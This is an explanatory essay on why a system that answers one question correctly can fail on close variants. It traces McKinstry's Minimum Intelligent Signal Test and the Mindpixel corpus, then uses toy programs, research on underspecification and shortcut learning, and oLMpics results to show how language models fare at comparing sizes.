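# Why a system that answers one question correctly can fail on a close variant: the "is the sun bigger than my foot" problem

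## Where does the question about the sun and the foot come from?

"Is the sun bigger than my foot?" comes from a collection of yes/no questions that Chris McKinstry, a software developer, gathered in the 1990s and 2000s. He wanted to test whether a machine is intelligent without holding a conversation with it. In his Minimum Intelligent Signal Test, a system answers many such questions and is scored on how often its answers match those of people. Critics objected that a system may get the question about the foot right and still fail when "my foot" becomes "my hand", "my liver", "an egg yolk" or "Alpha Centauri A".

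The objection is older than today's language models, but the same doubt arises whenever someone tests one with a list of questions. A language model is a program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to compute how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding words. It answers a question by producing likely words one at a time, and its developers have usually trained it further on examples of good answers.

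A *probe* is a test question whose right answer the tester knows in advance, such as the question about the foot. A *fixed list* is a finite set of probes that someone writes before the test and does not change in response to the system's answers. The *answer key* is the record of right answers that the tester uses to score the system, and its answer to the foot question is "yes". The *question space* is every question that anyone could ask the system, and a fixed list covers a small part of it.

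A *variant* is a question made by slightly changing a probe. A *reworded variant*, such as "Is the sun larger than my foot?", has the same meaning as the original and therefore the same right answer. A *substituted variant* replaces one object, number or detail, which may change the right answer. If an egg yolk replaces the foot, the answer is still yes. If Alpha Centauri A, the largest star in the nearest star system to ours, replaces the foot, the answer becomes no, because that star is about a fifth wider than the sun. A *linked variant* has a right answer that follows logically from the answers to other questions. For example, if the sun is bigger than my foot, the answer to "Is my foot bigger than the sun?" must be no.

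*Brittleness* means answering a question correctly but failing variants that are no harder for a person who understands it. A system that is right about the foot and wrong about the egg yolk is brittle, because nobody who understands the first question would get the second wrong. A wrong answer about Alpha Centauri A is weaker evidence of brittleness, since many people who know how the sun compares with a foot have never learned the size of that star.

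### The test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a judge exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a human. The Loebner Prize later made this test an annual competition, and Chris McKinstry was preparing an entry for 1995. *Chris McKinstry Replies* (2000), his answers to readers of the technology site Slashdot, describes the program, which he called Jackie. It looked up each typed sentence in a database of stored replies. If it found no exact match, it looked for a stored sentence that sounded similar, had the same words in a different order, or matched when both sentences were roughly coded by concept.

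Jackie is a convenient first example of brittleness. "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Is my foot bigger than the sun?" contain the same seven words. If the database held only the first question, matching questions by their alphabetically sorted words would return "yes" for the second too.

McKinstry never entered the program. The organiser, Hugh Loebner, changed the rules so that entries had to handle sound and video, and McKinstry withdrew in protest, arguing that intelligence does not depend on how much information a channel carries. He reasoned that a person locked in a box could prove their intelligence through yes/no answers alone, so the smallest signal of intelligence must be a single bit. In later writing quoted in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)* (Łupkowski and Jurowska, 2019), he also objected that Turing's test gives an all-or-nothing verdict, which doesn't help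 someone building a system find out whether the latest version is slightly better than the one before.

McKinstry's *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* (1997) sets out a four-step procedure. The tester first assembles N items, each of which people can answer in one of two ways. Their responses must be statistically stable, meaning largely the same from person to person, both when people try to answer sensibly and when they deliberately try not to. According to Łupkowski and Jurowska, the expected answer should be "yes" for about half the items and "no" for the other half, so that a system gains nothing by tending to say yes.

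In the second step, the tester presents the items, normally as text, and records the responses. If the test is run again, the items come in a new random order. In the third step, an experimenter working double-blind marks each item-response pair as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence. McKinstry expected that a computer could easily take over this step, since human answers have already established what counts as consistent.

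The last step is arithmetic. Let I be the number of responses consistent with human intelligence and E the number of inconsistent ones, which McKinstry calls "evasive". The scores are

p(I) = I/N and p(E) = E/N, with p(I) + p(E) = 1.

A system that answers 90 of 100 items as people do has p(I) = .9 and p(E) = .1. A system that answers at random should score near .5 on both. McKinstry calls a system intelligent if its score differs statistically from a random system's, in either direction. He includes scores below chance because a system that is wrong nearly every time must have some way of telling which answer is right. He credits a system with average human intelligence if its score does not differ statistically from an average human's. Guessing is less likely to produce a high score on a longer list.

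McKinstry also describes p(I) as the probability that the system is intelligent and cooperative, and p(E) as the probability that it is intelligent and evasive. This cannot be right, because the two figures always add up to 1, which would make every system, even a tossed coin, certain to be intelligent. The figures make more sense as shares of the answers.

Two of the rules affect the question about the sun and the foot. One is that every item must stand on its own, and McKinstry reshuffles the order so that no item depends on another. The test can include both the original question and "Is my foot bigger than the sun?", but the grader marks each answer separately, so the score does not show whether the two answers conflict. A system that says yes to both contradicts itself and still earns one point out of two. If another system says no to the original and yes to the reversed question, its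 answers agree with each other, but it earns nothing because both are false. The test therefore does not measure *consistency*, the agreement among a system's answers to linked or reworded variants, whether or not those answers are true.

The other rule is that people's answers to a question must be stable. "Is the sun bigger than Alpha Centauri A?" has an answer that astronomers have measured, but most people would have to guess. Their guesses would probably split, which would disqualify the question. McKinstry notes in a footnote that, in practice, an item is stable for the group that validated it, such as undergraduate psychology students, so the question would qualify if the group were astronomers. Of the four substitutions in the critics' example, the one that changes the right answer is also the one the test would most likely exclude.

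### The Mindpixel project

McKinstry needed many items with validated answers to run his test at scale. By his own count, he had collected about 450,000 through a web form in 1995, and in his paper he set a target of a million validated items by the start of 2000. A larger effort, the website Mindpixel, ran from 2000 to 2005. Volunteers contributed and checked *mindpixels*, which were yes/no statements or questions with their answers.

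Circa2000's *Teaching the Web to Think* (2001) reports that a visitor who submitted an item then had to check ten earlier ones by rating their "truth" and "value"; other accounts put the number at twenty. Volunteers whose ratings regularly differed from the majority's lost standing, and the project eventually shut them out. Volunteers also lost standing for writing items that other people could not agree on. According to Circa2000, the site collected nearly 8 million ratings of more than 355,000 items in its first year, or about 22 ratings per item.

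The volunteers recorded falsehoods as well as truths, so a yes/no corpus can include facts that an encyclopedia doesn't state, such as that chairs are inedible or that the moon is not made of cheese. But when Łupkowski and Jurowska drew questions from the project for an experiment, they had to discard vulgar ones and some that made no sense, such as "Was thomas nixon born in year?"

By January 2004 the project counted 1.4 million mindpixels. It lost its free server in September 2005, and McKinstry died in January 2006. The full database is probably gone, but a text file of about 80,000 items remains, less than 6 percent of the 2004 total. The file is known as GAC-80K, after the project's name for its database, Generic Artificial Consciousness.

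Since many people rated each item, the project could record how far they agreed as well as which answer was more common. *Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making* (McKinstry, Dale and Spivey, 2008), published after McKinstry's death, defines the truth value of a mindpixel as the proportion of participants who called it true. "Should you brush your teeth everyday?" has a value of 1.0, "Is murder sometimes justifiable?" .6, "Is the sky ever green?" .3 and "Is a thousand more than a billion?" .0. The literal answer to the question about the sky is yes, because an aurora can turn it green, but most participants said no. A truth value measures agreement, which could easily differ from the truth for a question like the one about Alpha Centauri A.

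The experiment in the same paper suggests how much is lost when an answer key stores only a yes or no for each question. McKinstry and colleagues played eleven mindpixel questions over headphones to 141 college-age people and tracked the computer mouse as each person moved it to a box marked YES or NO. The movements were most irregular for questions with truth values near the middle of the scale. People also moved the mouse more slowly when answering "no", and its path curved towards the YES box more than paths to YES curved towards the NO box.

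*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) still uses a proportion, defining the human rating of a statement as the share of people who agreed with it. The ratings came from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, in September 2022.

### The criticism, and what McKinstry wrote

The critics imagined a system whose knowledge consists of mindpixels. Such a system, they argued, would be easy to catch out, because no finite set of questions from human authors can supply the right answers to every yes/no question that someone might ask. The file holds the foot; it need not hold the hand, the liver, the egg yolk or the star. (Whether a longer file could ever close the gap is a separate argument, which comes later.)

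Nobody seems to know who first made this objection. Encyclopedia accounts credit it to unnamed critics, and the accompanying reply is a conjecture about what McKinstry "might have" said. According to that reply, a truly intelligent system would work out the new answers from what it knows about the sizes of things, answering yes for the hand, the liver and the egg yolk, and "don't know" for Alpha Centauri A. On this view, the test was meant to examine intelligent systems, not to show how to build one.

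The reply has two problems. The test requires a yes or no, so a system can't answer "don't know". And McKinstry did think of his corpus as material for building a mind. In his 1997 paper, he already suggested that self-organising systems might develop human-like intelligence from a very large set of items and responses, without a programmer's intervention.

He went further in his Slashdot answers of 2000, where he wrote that computers know nothing of human existence. He saw only two remedies. Either someone had to write a "magic" program that could go out into the world and learn as a child does, or people had to sit down and "type in ALL the data", which was the option he chose. Taken literally, this is the position the critics attacked, because "all the data" would have to include separate entries for the egg yolk and the liver.

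The same answers show that McKinstry did not expect the typed data to be enough on its own. He describes the corpus as a "fitness test", a term from artificial evolution, in which a program generates many candidate systems, scores each one and breeds the next generation from the best. Other researchers would use the mindpixels to score systems that learned or evolved. He also recalls asking Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, whether one could train a neural network on a database of yes/no propositions to resemble a human being. Minsky said it was possible, but the training corpus would have to be enormous.

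McKinstry came closest to answering the objection in 2002, in a newsgroup exchange with a reader who had no idea what to do with McKinstry's "collection of factoids". In *Re: Millionth Mindpixel Created Today!*, McKinstry (2002) replied with the abstract of a book chapter he had written. According to the abstract, the corpus would guide the evolution of a "universal hypergeometry capable of classifying new propositions". By a hypergeometry he meant a kind of many-dimensional map of meaning and emotion. A system that classifies new propositions correctly would answer the question about the egg yolk without having stored it.

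So the criticism is right about a system that only looks answers up, but McKinstry planned something different. However, he published only a plan. The abstract describes a "possible method" and reports no system that had learned from the foot question and then answered the egg yolk question correctly. A programmer later turned the surviving file into a small open-source program that answers questions outside the file. It places each proposition on a chart according to the sound of its words and answers a new question based on the question's position on that chart. This is generalisation of a sort, but the sound of the word "yolk" is unrelated to a yolk's size.

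### Do people agree on the answers?

The scheme depends on its answer key, which in turn depends on the claim that people agree on the answers. Łupkowski and Jurowska tested that claim with 50 questions from the project. These did not include the question about the foot, but they did include other comparisons, such as whether wood is harder than diamond and whether a second is shorter than a minute. One group of 137 people answered yes or no. A second group of 126 saw the questions with the project's recorded answers. They were told that a computer program had given these answers, and they rated each one from 1 ("I strongly agree") to 5 ("I strongly disagree").

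The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement they should expect by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of people who give the same response to a question, averaged over all the questions. Pₑ is the share that would match if everyone picked responses at random, in the same proportions as the whole group. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when the level of agreement matches what chance would produce.

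Kappa was 0.79 for the people who answered the questions themselves, which Łupkowski and Jurowska class as substantial agreement. The answer key for the 50 questions has 25 yeses and 25 noes, so chance agreement should be about one half. With that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.79 means that two people picked at random gave the same answer to roughly nine questions in ten. Kappa was 0.05 for the judges, barely above chance. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that answering the questions is easy but evaluating the answers is not.

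The size of that gap should be interpreted with caution because the two groups used different response scales. There are more ways to differ with five options than with two. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the options, so it treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5.

Even with a low kappa, the judges may have given the same rating most of the time, because nearly all the answers they rated were correct. Suppose that 90 percent of their ratings were "I strongly agree" and the rest were spread evenly over the other four options. Chance agreement would then be about 81 percent, and a kappa of 0.05 would mean that two judges gave the same rating about 82 percent of the time. Łupkowski and Jurowska report the kappa values without the distribution of ratings, so a reader cannot tell how far apart the judges were. The judges were also older than the people who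 answered (38 on average, compared with 29), and more of them were women (83 percent, compared with 40 percent).

The judges' written comments are better evidence that something changes when people assess an answer instead of giving one. Some judges lacked the necessary knowledge. For the question "Has SETI discovered extraterrestrial life?", one said that they would first have to check what SETI is (the search for signals from other civilisations). Others looked for exceptions. The recorded answer is that Napoleon is dead, but judges pointed out that some other Napoleon may be alive, or that a roommate's cat named Napoleon is. Judges even commented that "Do people sometimes lie?", with the recorded answer "yes", was controversial or that the answer depends.

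The key is still right about Napoleon, because people who answer a question quickly settle on its ordinary meaning and then largely agree on the answer. The key records that answer but not the ordinary meaning or the background knowledge that the question assumes. A question about Idaho is common sense in one country and geography in another, as McKinstry implied in the footnote about the validating group. Even with automatic grading, someone has to settle such doubts once, when writing the key.

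McKinstry also expected common-sense questions to be hard for machines, but Łupkowski and Jurowska think this expectation had become outdated. They point to work that Peter Turney published in 2001 on questions that the cognitive scientist Robert French had devised to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. One question was how good "Flugly" would be as a name for various characters. Turney's program relied only on how closely words and phrases are associated in a huge collection of text, which it computed from search engine results. On a scale from 1 to 10, it gave Flugly a 1 for a glamorous actress, a 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and a 10 for a child's teddy bear. French had expected people to rank them in much the same order.

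## How can a system be right about a foot and wrong about an egg yolk or a star?

A right answer to "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" reveals little about how a system produced it. Programs that work in quite different ways can all give that answer and then go wrong on different variants. To see how, suppose that someone builds four small programs to answer this fixed list:

- Is the sun bigger than my foot? (Yes)
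- Is the sun bigger than the moon? (Yes)
- Is an egg yolk bigger than an egg? (No)
- Is a mouse bigger than an elephant? (No)

The *answer table* stores the four questions with their answers. It returns an answer only if a new question matches a stored one word for word.

The *matcher* stores the same four entries but does not need an exact match. It counts how many distinct words a new question shares with each stored question, then returns the answer to the stored question that shares the most words.

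The *sun rule* stores no questions at all. It returns "yes" if the first thing named is the sun and "no" otherwise.

The *size store* holds the width of each object. It looks up the two objects in the question and returns "yes" if the first width is larger.

All four programs answer the whole list correctly, so each would get the highest possible score, p(I) = 1, in McKinstry's test.

### Six variants

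The critics substituted a hand, a liver, an egg yolk and Alpha Centauri A, which gives four variants. Substituting Proxima Centauri, a much smaller star in the same system, gives a fifth, and reversing the question gives a sixth.

The right answers for the two stars depend on measurements. *The radii and limb darkenings of Alpha Centauri A and B* (2016) gives Alpha Centauri A a radius of 1.2234 times the sun's, with an uncertainty of about half a percent. The sun's standard radius is 695,700 km, so the sun is about 1.39 million km across and Alpha Centauri A about 1.70 million. *Proxima Centauri's Angular Diameter Revisited* (Anugu, Gallenne and colleagues, 2026) gives Proxima Centauri a radius of 0.162 times the sun's, which makes it about 225,000 km across. The other sizes in the table are rough everyday figures.

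| Question | Size of the object compared with the sun | Right answer | Answer table | Matcher | Sun rule | Size store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sun bigger than my hand? | 19 cm | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the sun bigger than my liver? | 20 cm | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the sun bigger than an egg yolk? | 3.5 cm | Yes | None | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Is the sun bigger than Alpha Centauri A? | 1,700,000 km | No | None | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
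| Is the sun bigger than Proxima Centauri? | 225,000 km | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is my foot bigger than the sun? | 25 cm | No | None | Yes (wrong) | No | No |

The answer table can't answer any of the six questions, because none of them is on its list. McKinstry's test requires a yes or no, so the table would have to guess, and it would get three right on average.

The matcher is right about the hand and the liver because those questions share six words with the stored question about the foot. It would also wrongly return "yes" to "Is the sun bigger than my galaxy?", which shares the same six words. The egg yolk question shares only five words with the foot question but six with "Is an egg yolk bigger than an egg?", so the matcher returns "no". It fails here because its list includes a true fact about egg yolks. This nearly matches the critics' example, in which the program is right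 about the foot and wrong about the egg yolk. The reversed question fails because the matcher doesn't take word order into account.

Adding entries to the list can make the matcher worse. If someone adds the question about Alpha Centauri A with its correct answer, "no", the matcher will get that question right. But the new entry also becomes the closest match for the question about Proxima Centauri, because both contain the word "Centauri". The matcher then wrongly answers "no" to the Proxima Centauri question, which it used to get right.

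The sun rule gets five of the six right, although it uses no information about size. It is a *shortcut*, a rule that answers the tested questions correctly for reasons unrelated to why those answers are correct. Only the Alpha Centauri A variant exposes it, and McKinstry's test would probably exclude that question. Without it, the rule would get a perfect score. "Is an elephant bigger than a mouse?" would also expose the rule, so the choice of variants matters as much as their number.

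The size store gets all six right, but it has an advantage because someone has entered the widths of the hand, the liver and the stars, which are not in the four questions on the list.

### Matching by sound

McKinstry's program Jackie worked much like the matcher, and so does mpgac, which a programmer built to chart the surviving mindpixels by sound. Mpgac gives each proposition two coordinates, one from its phonemes, the units of sound in speech, and one from Soundex, a code that groups words that sound alike. In the resulting image, green points mark propositions that are probably true, blue or red points mark ones that are probably false, and black areas contain no propositions. The program uses only this image to answer a new question.

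Matching words by sound helps with misspelled questions, because a misspelled word usually sounds much like the correct one, but it doesn't help with size. Standard Soundex keeps a word's first letter and turns the later consonants into digits, so "moon" and "man" both become M500. "Is the moon bigger than a house?" and "Is the man bigger than a house?" therefore get the same code, though their answers differ. The phoneme coordinate may separate them, but only by sound.

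The programmer used sound because he conjectured that it has some systematic relationship to meaning, and that people first guess what a new word means from familiar words that sound like it. He expected mpgac to do measurably better than chance on common-sense questions and no better than chance on expert knowledge. Even if it does, a system that scores slightly above chance over many questions could still fail on any particular one, including the egg yolk.

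### Matching by association

A program can get closer to meaning by using the words that tend to appear near a given word. Turney, in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, describes PMI-IR, which he built to choose the best synonym for a word from several options. The name stands for *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how strongly two words are associated, and *information retrieval*, which here means a web search engine. For each option, the score is

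score(choice) = log₂ [p(problem & choice) / (p(problem) × p(choice))]

Here "problem" is the word that needs a synonym. The top of the fraction is the probability that the two words occur together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. A score of 0 means the words are unrelated, and a higher score means they occur together more often than chance predicts.

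The logarithm and p(problem) don't affect which option wins, so Turney dropped them. That leaves p(problem & choice) / p(choice), the probability of finding the problem word given the option. He estimated it by counting pages in AltaVista, a search engine that then indexed about 350 million of them:

hits(problem NEAR choice) / hits(choice)

NEAR means within ten words, in either order. In one question the problem word was "levied" and the options were "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". Turney left out pages where the words appeared near "not", to reduce the scores of opposites. Of the 1,147,535 remaining pages with "imposed", 2,299 had "levied" nearby. That share is about 56 times the share for "believed", the runner-up, so the program correctly chose "imposed".

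With this version of the score, PMI-IR answered 59 of 80 synonym questions correctly, or 73.75%. The questions came from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), on which applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Eighty questions are too few to establish that the program was better than the applicants. *Combining Independent Modules in Lexical Multiple-Choice Problems* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 83% for the program's score. It also reports that a later method, which combines the results of several programs, scored 97.5% on the same questions.

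In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) also used PMI-IR to produce the ratings of "Flugly" as a name for an actress, an accountant and a teddy bear. Because "Flugly" is an invented name, he searched for words beginning with "Flu". He wrote the search query for each question himself, allowing only one attempt per question. The searches found such a word near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833. He then rescaled the three shares to a range from 1 to 10, which gave ratings of 1, 2 and 10.

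The single page for the actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Without that page, the actress would still have had the lowest score and a rating of 1, so it did not produce the right answer. But two of the three ratings rest on a total of five pages. The rating for the teddy bear is probably better supported, since many of the 421 pages are likely to contain "Fluffy", and French's own explanation was that the name calls up words like "fluffy".

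Łupkowski and Jurowska treat these results as evidence about McKinstry's questions, but Turney tested PMI-IR on synonyms and ratings, not on which of two things is bigger. It would probably do badly on such comparisons, because the full formula gives "sun" and "foot" the same score in either order. Any rule that turns that score alone into a yes or no must give the same answer to "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Is my foot bigger than the sun?", so it will get one of them wrong.

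The simplified score does depend on the order, but in a way that has nothing to do with size. Dividing the score for one order by the score for the other cancels the pages on which both words appear:

p(sun | foot) / p(foot | sun) = p(sun) / p(foot)

The only remaining cue is how common each word is. People write about eggs far more often than about Proxima Centauri, so a program that treated the more common word as the bigger object would rank the egg as bigger than the star.

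Someone could instead check whether each object appears more often near "big" or near "small". Turney rated smells in a similar way, comparing "nice" with "bad", but "newly cut grass" got the top rating of 10 based on a single page. Turney also points out that "big" may be as strongly associated with "small" as with "large", because opposites appear in similar contexts. In addition, people describe things as big or small for their kind. A big egg yolk is big for an egg yolk, while astronomers call Proxima Centauri a dwarf, so this method could easily rank the egg yolk above the star.

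A program may still be able to learn sizes from text, which also contains measurements and explicit comparisons. Language models extract much more from text than pairs of neighbouring words, and the experiments described next test whether they extract sizes.

### What a thousand sizes can settle

Suppose there are 1,000 objects of different sizes. Any of them can come first in "Is X bigger than Y?", and any of the other 999 can come second, so there are 999,000 possible questions. An answer table needs an entry for each question, whereas a size store needs only 1,000 numbers. Adding another object takes one more number in the store but 2,000 more entries in the table, because the new object can come first or second with each of the old ones.

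Answers from the size store also cannot contradict one another, because they all come from the same set of numbers. If the sun's number is larger than the foot's, the answer to "is my foot bigger than the sun?" must be "no". If the foot's number is also larger than the egg yolk's, the sun's number must be larger than the egg yolk's too.

A list of answers could establish the size order of the 1,000 objects without giving any sizes. If the objects were lined up from largest to smallest, it would be enough to know that each is bigger than the next. Those 999 answers logically determine all the others, but only a system that draws the inferences can benefit. A lookup table with the same 999 entries would have no answer for the remaining 998,001 questions.

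The size store fails in its own ways. If nobody has entered a width for the egg yolk, it cannot answer any question about egg yolks. A wrong number does more damage, because it affects many answers at once. If someone enters the egg yolk's 35 millimetres as 35 centimetres, the store will treat the yolk as bigger than the foot, the hand and the liver. That makes six answers wrong, one in each direction for each of the three. The answers still agree with one another, so a check for contradictions would not find the mistake. Asking about the sun and the egg yolk would not reveal it either, because the store still gets that question right.

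A number can also be an accurate measurement of the wrong quantity. *Precision Millimeter Astrometry of the α Centauri AB System* (Akeson, Beichman and colleagues, 2021) gives Alpha Centauri A an apparent width, the angle it covers in the sky, of 8.5 milliarcseconds. The sun covers about half a degree, more than 200,000 times as much. If the store held apparent widths instead of real ones, the system would wrongly conclude that the sun is bigger than Alpha Centauri A.

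A small error in an object's size matters less when the object is compared with something much larger or smaller. In 2019, researchers put the radius of Proxima Centauri at 0.154 times the sun's, about 5 percent below the value that Anugu and colleagues later obtained. The new figure changes which is bigger only when Proxima Centauri is compared with an object between about 214,000 and 225,000 km across, and the sun is far larger than that.

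The store is also limited to one meaning of "bigger". A garden hose is longer than a car but takes up less space, and a single number for each object cannot represent both facts.

### Why training need not produce a store of sizes

A system that learns from many questions may not end up with a store of sizes, even though such a store is compact. Training a language model, or any other neural network, means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that its output gets closer to the right answers. All four programs at the start of this section already match the answer key perfectly, so if matching the key is the only goal, nothing in the list favors sizes over the sun rule.

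In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different systems that do equally well on test questions from the same source as the training questions. These systems may behave very differently on other questions, and details that developers choose for convenience may determine which system they get.

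The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early data can therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, even though the models fitted the early data identically.

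D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies on the same text, then made 20 versions of each by training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. On a standard test, all of them scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent. The researchers then tested the models on questions designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share many words. On most of these tests, the scores varied much more, and a model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score.

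The models' shortcuts also varied. On a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, their accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 percent, but the correlation between their choices and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with nearly identical scores can therefore reach their answers in different ways. BERT is tiny compared with current language models, so the latest models may vary more or less than this.

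In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position, and all three rules would work equally well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

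They distinguish three kinds of rule: those that work only on the training examples, shortcuts that also work on new examples of the same kind, and the rule that people intended. The answer table is an extreme case of the first kind, since it fails on any question it has not stored. The sun rule is a shortcut. It would pass a test made up entirely of new questions if the answer was "yes" to every question that began with the sun and "no" to all the others. The size store is the intended solution. Testing with unseen questions would therefore reveal the flaw in the answer table but could miss the one in the sun rule.

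Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts, because the larger dataset often contains the same patterns. The sun rule would still work on a million questions about whether the sun is bigger than some household object. It would fail if the data included even one question about an elephant and a mouse, though a slightly longer rule could cover that case too.

A varied list may still push a system towards learning sizes, even though no entry mentions them. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training methods favour simple rules. For the four questions on the list, the sun rule is simpler than a store of sizes. But if a list includes hundreds of objects in many combinations, the set of special rules must grow until storing 1,000 sizes and comparing them is simpler. The strength of this effect depends on the system, its training and whether people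 include close comparisons. Volunteers probably write about the sun and a foot more readily than about a hand and a liver, and a rule that objects in the sky are bigger than objects in the house would handle most questions of the first sort.

Sometimes the training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on doctors' ink marks on suspicious spots. The marks helped it classify the training pictures but would be missing when it had to make its own diagnosis. A list of mindpixels could create the same problem because its answer key records what most people answered. If most volunteers believed that the sun is bigger than any other star, a system would have to answer, incorrectly, that the sun is bigger than Alpha Centauri A to get full marks.

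## What happened when language models were asked which of two things is bigger?

People leave out what their readers already know, such as the fact that the sun is bigger than a foot. A language model learns from what people have written, so the most obvious comparisons may appear rarely or never in its training text. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between how often people write about something and how common it is.

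In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, phrases such as "her eyes" appeared 18.5 million times. Similar phrases appeared 247,000 times for livers and 47,000 times for spleens, although nearly everyone has all three. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that treated these counts as a measure of how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

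Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave obvious facts unstated. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they say that people give as much information as their listeners need and no more. They also say that people prefer to talk about what is interesting. A writer will mention that a pencil is blue but not bother to say that one is yellow. They include the fact that "bigger" and "smaller" exclude each other among the things hardly anyone states. So text tends to omit many obvious sizes and the rule that a reader would need to compare them.

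Obvious facts do leave indirect traces in text, however. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks. Similarly, a sentence about carrying a laptop onto an airplane implies that the airplane is bigger. Researchers can test whether a language model picks up enough of these hints to compare sizes.

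### Filling in the blank

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, ran an early test of this kind on five models, three versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers trained it on ten times as much text. Both learned by guessing words that had been blanked out of sentences, so the researchers gave them sentences of this form:

The size of a nail is usually much ___ than the size of a house.

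They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "larger" or to "smaller". To build the sentences, they grouped objects by their median size in an existing database of quantities and corrected errors by hand. A nail, a pen, a laptop, a table, a house, an airplane, a city and the sun each came from a different group, in increasing order of size.

The researchers tested each model without any extra training and again after training it on comparisons between animals. The training sentences used 127 animals and the test used 35 other objects, so no model could pass by remembering an object from those sentences. The researchers also trained a simple baseline that represented each word by a fixed list of numbers and had not learned from whole sentences. Two of the researchers answered the questions themselves and got them all right.

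| Model | Score with no extra training | Best score after training on animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 84% | 91% |
| BERT-Base | 56% | 72% |
| BERT-WWM | 55% | 81% |
| BERT-Large | 52% | 66% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 50% | 74% |
| Baseline | 46% | 74% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only RoBERTa-Large clearly had some ability to compare sizes before the extra training. The scores after that training are weaker evidence of what the models had learned from text, because the baseline also reached 74%. RoBERTa-Base initially scored no better than guessing, which suggests that RoBERTa's larger body of text was not enough by itself and that model size mattered too.

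Talmor and colleagues also cut each sentence down to the two objects and the blank. This lowered RoBERTa-Large's score, averaged over training, by 26 points but made little difference to most of the other models. If RoBERTa-Large had only learned which answer went with which pair of objects during the extra training, it should have done about as well without the rest of the sentence.

Its mistakes are more informative than its score. The researchers took the eight objects listed above and tried every pair in both orders, which makes 56 sentences. RoBERTa-Large got 47 right. Most of the errors involved objects of neighbouring sizes or the sun. When the sun came first, the model always chose "larger", which was correct. These are its choices when the sun came second, where the right answer is always "smaller":

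| Sentence | RoBERTa-Large's choice |
|---|---|
| A nail is ... than the sun | Smaller |
| A pen is ... than the sun | Smaller |
| A laptop is ... than the sun | Smaller |
| A table is ... than the sun | Larger (wrong) |
| A house is ... than the sun | Larger (wrong) |
| An airplane is ... than the sun | Larger (wrong) |
| A city is ... than the sun | Larger (wrong) |

Talmor and colleagues conclude that when a sentence mentioned the sun, the model mostly chose "larger" and ignored the rest of the sentence. That fits 11 of the 14 sentences about the sun, including the pair in which it chose "larger" both for the sun compared with a city and for a city compared with the sun. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored everything else would also have chosen "larger" for a nail compared with the sun, and this one didn't.

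This is close to the failure that McKinstry's critics imagined. The model failed when asked about a table, though a person would find that question no harder than one about a pen. A tester who compared the sun only with things about the size of a foot would probably have found nothing wrong, whichever was named first.

In the same paper's test of age comparison, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy depended heavily on context. The model was right 98% of the time when it had to say whether a person of one age was younger or older than a person of another, and 76% of the time when the sentence gave years of birth instead. When the years of birth were small numbers in the usual range of people's ages, its accuracy fell to 12%. Someone born in the year 20 is older than someone born in the year 30, but the model usually gave the opposite answer, as if the numbers were ages.

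Low scores in these tests don't prove that a model lacked the information. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings and kept the one with the highest average score across the models, but a different wording might have worked better for a particular model. All five models are also old, and later ones learned to answer questions directly.

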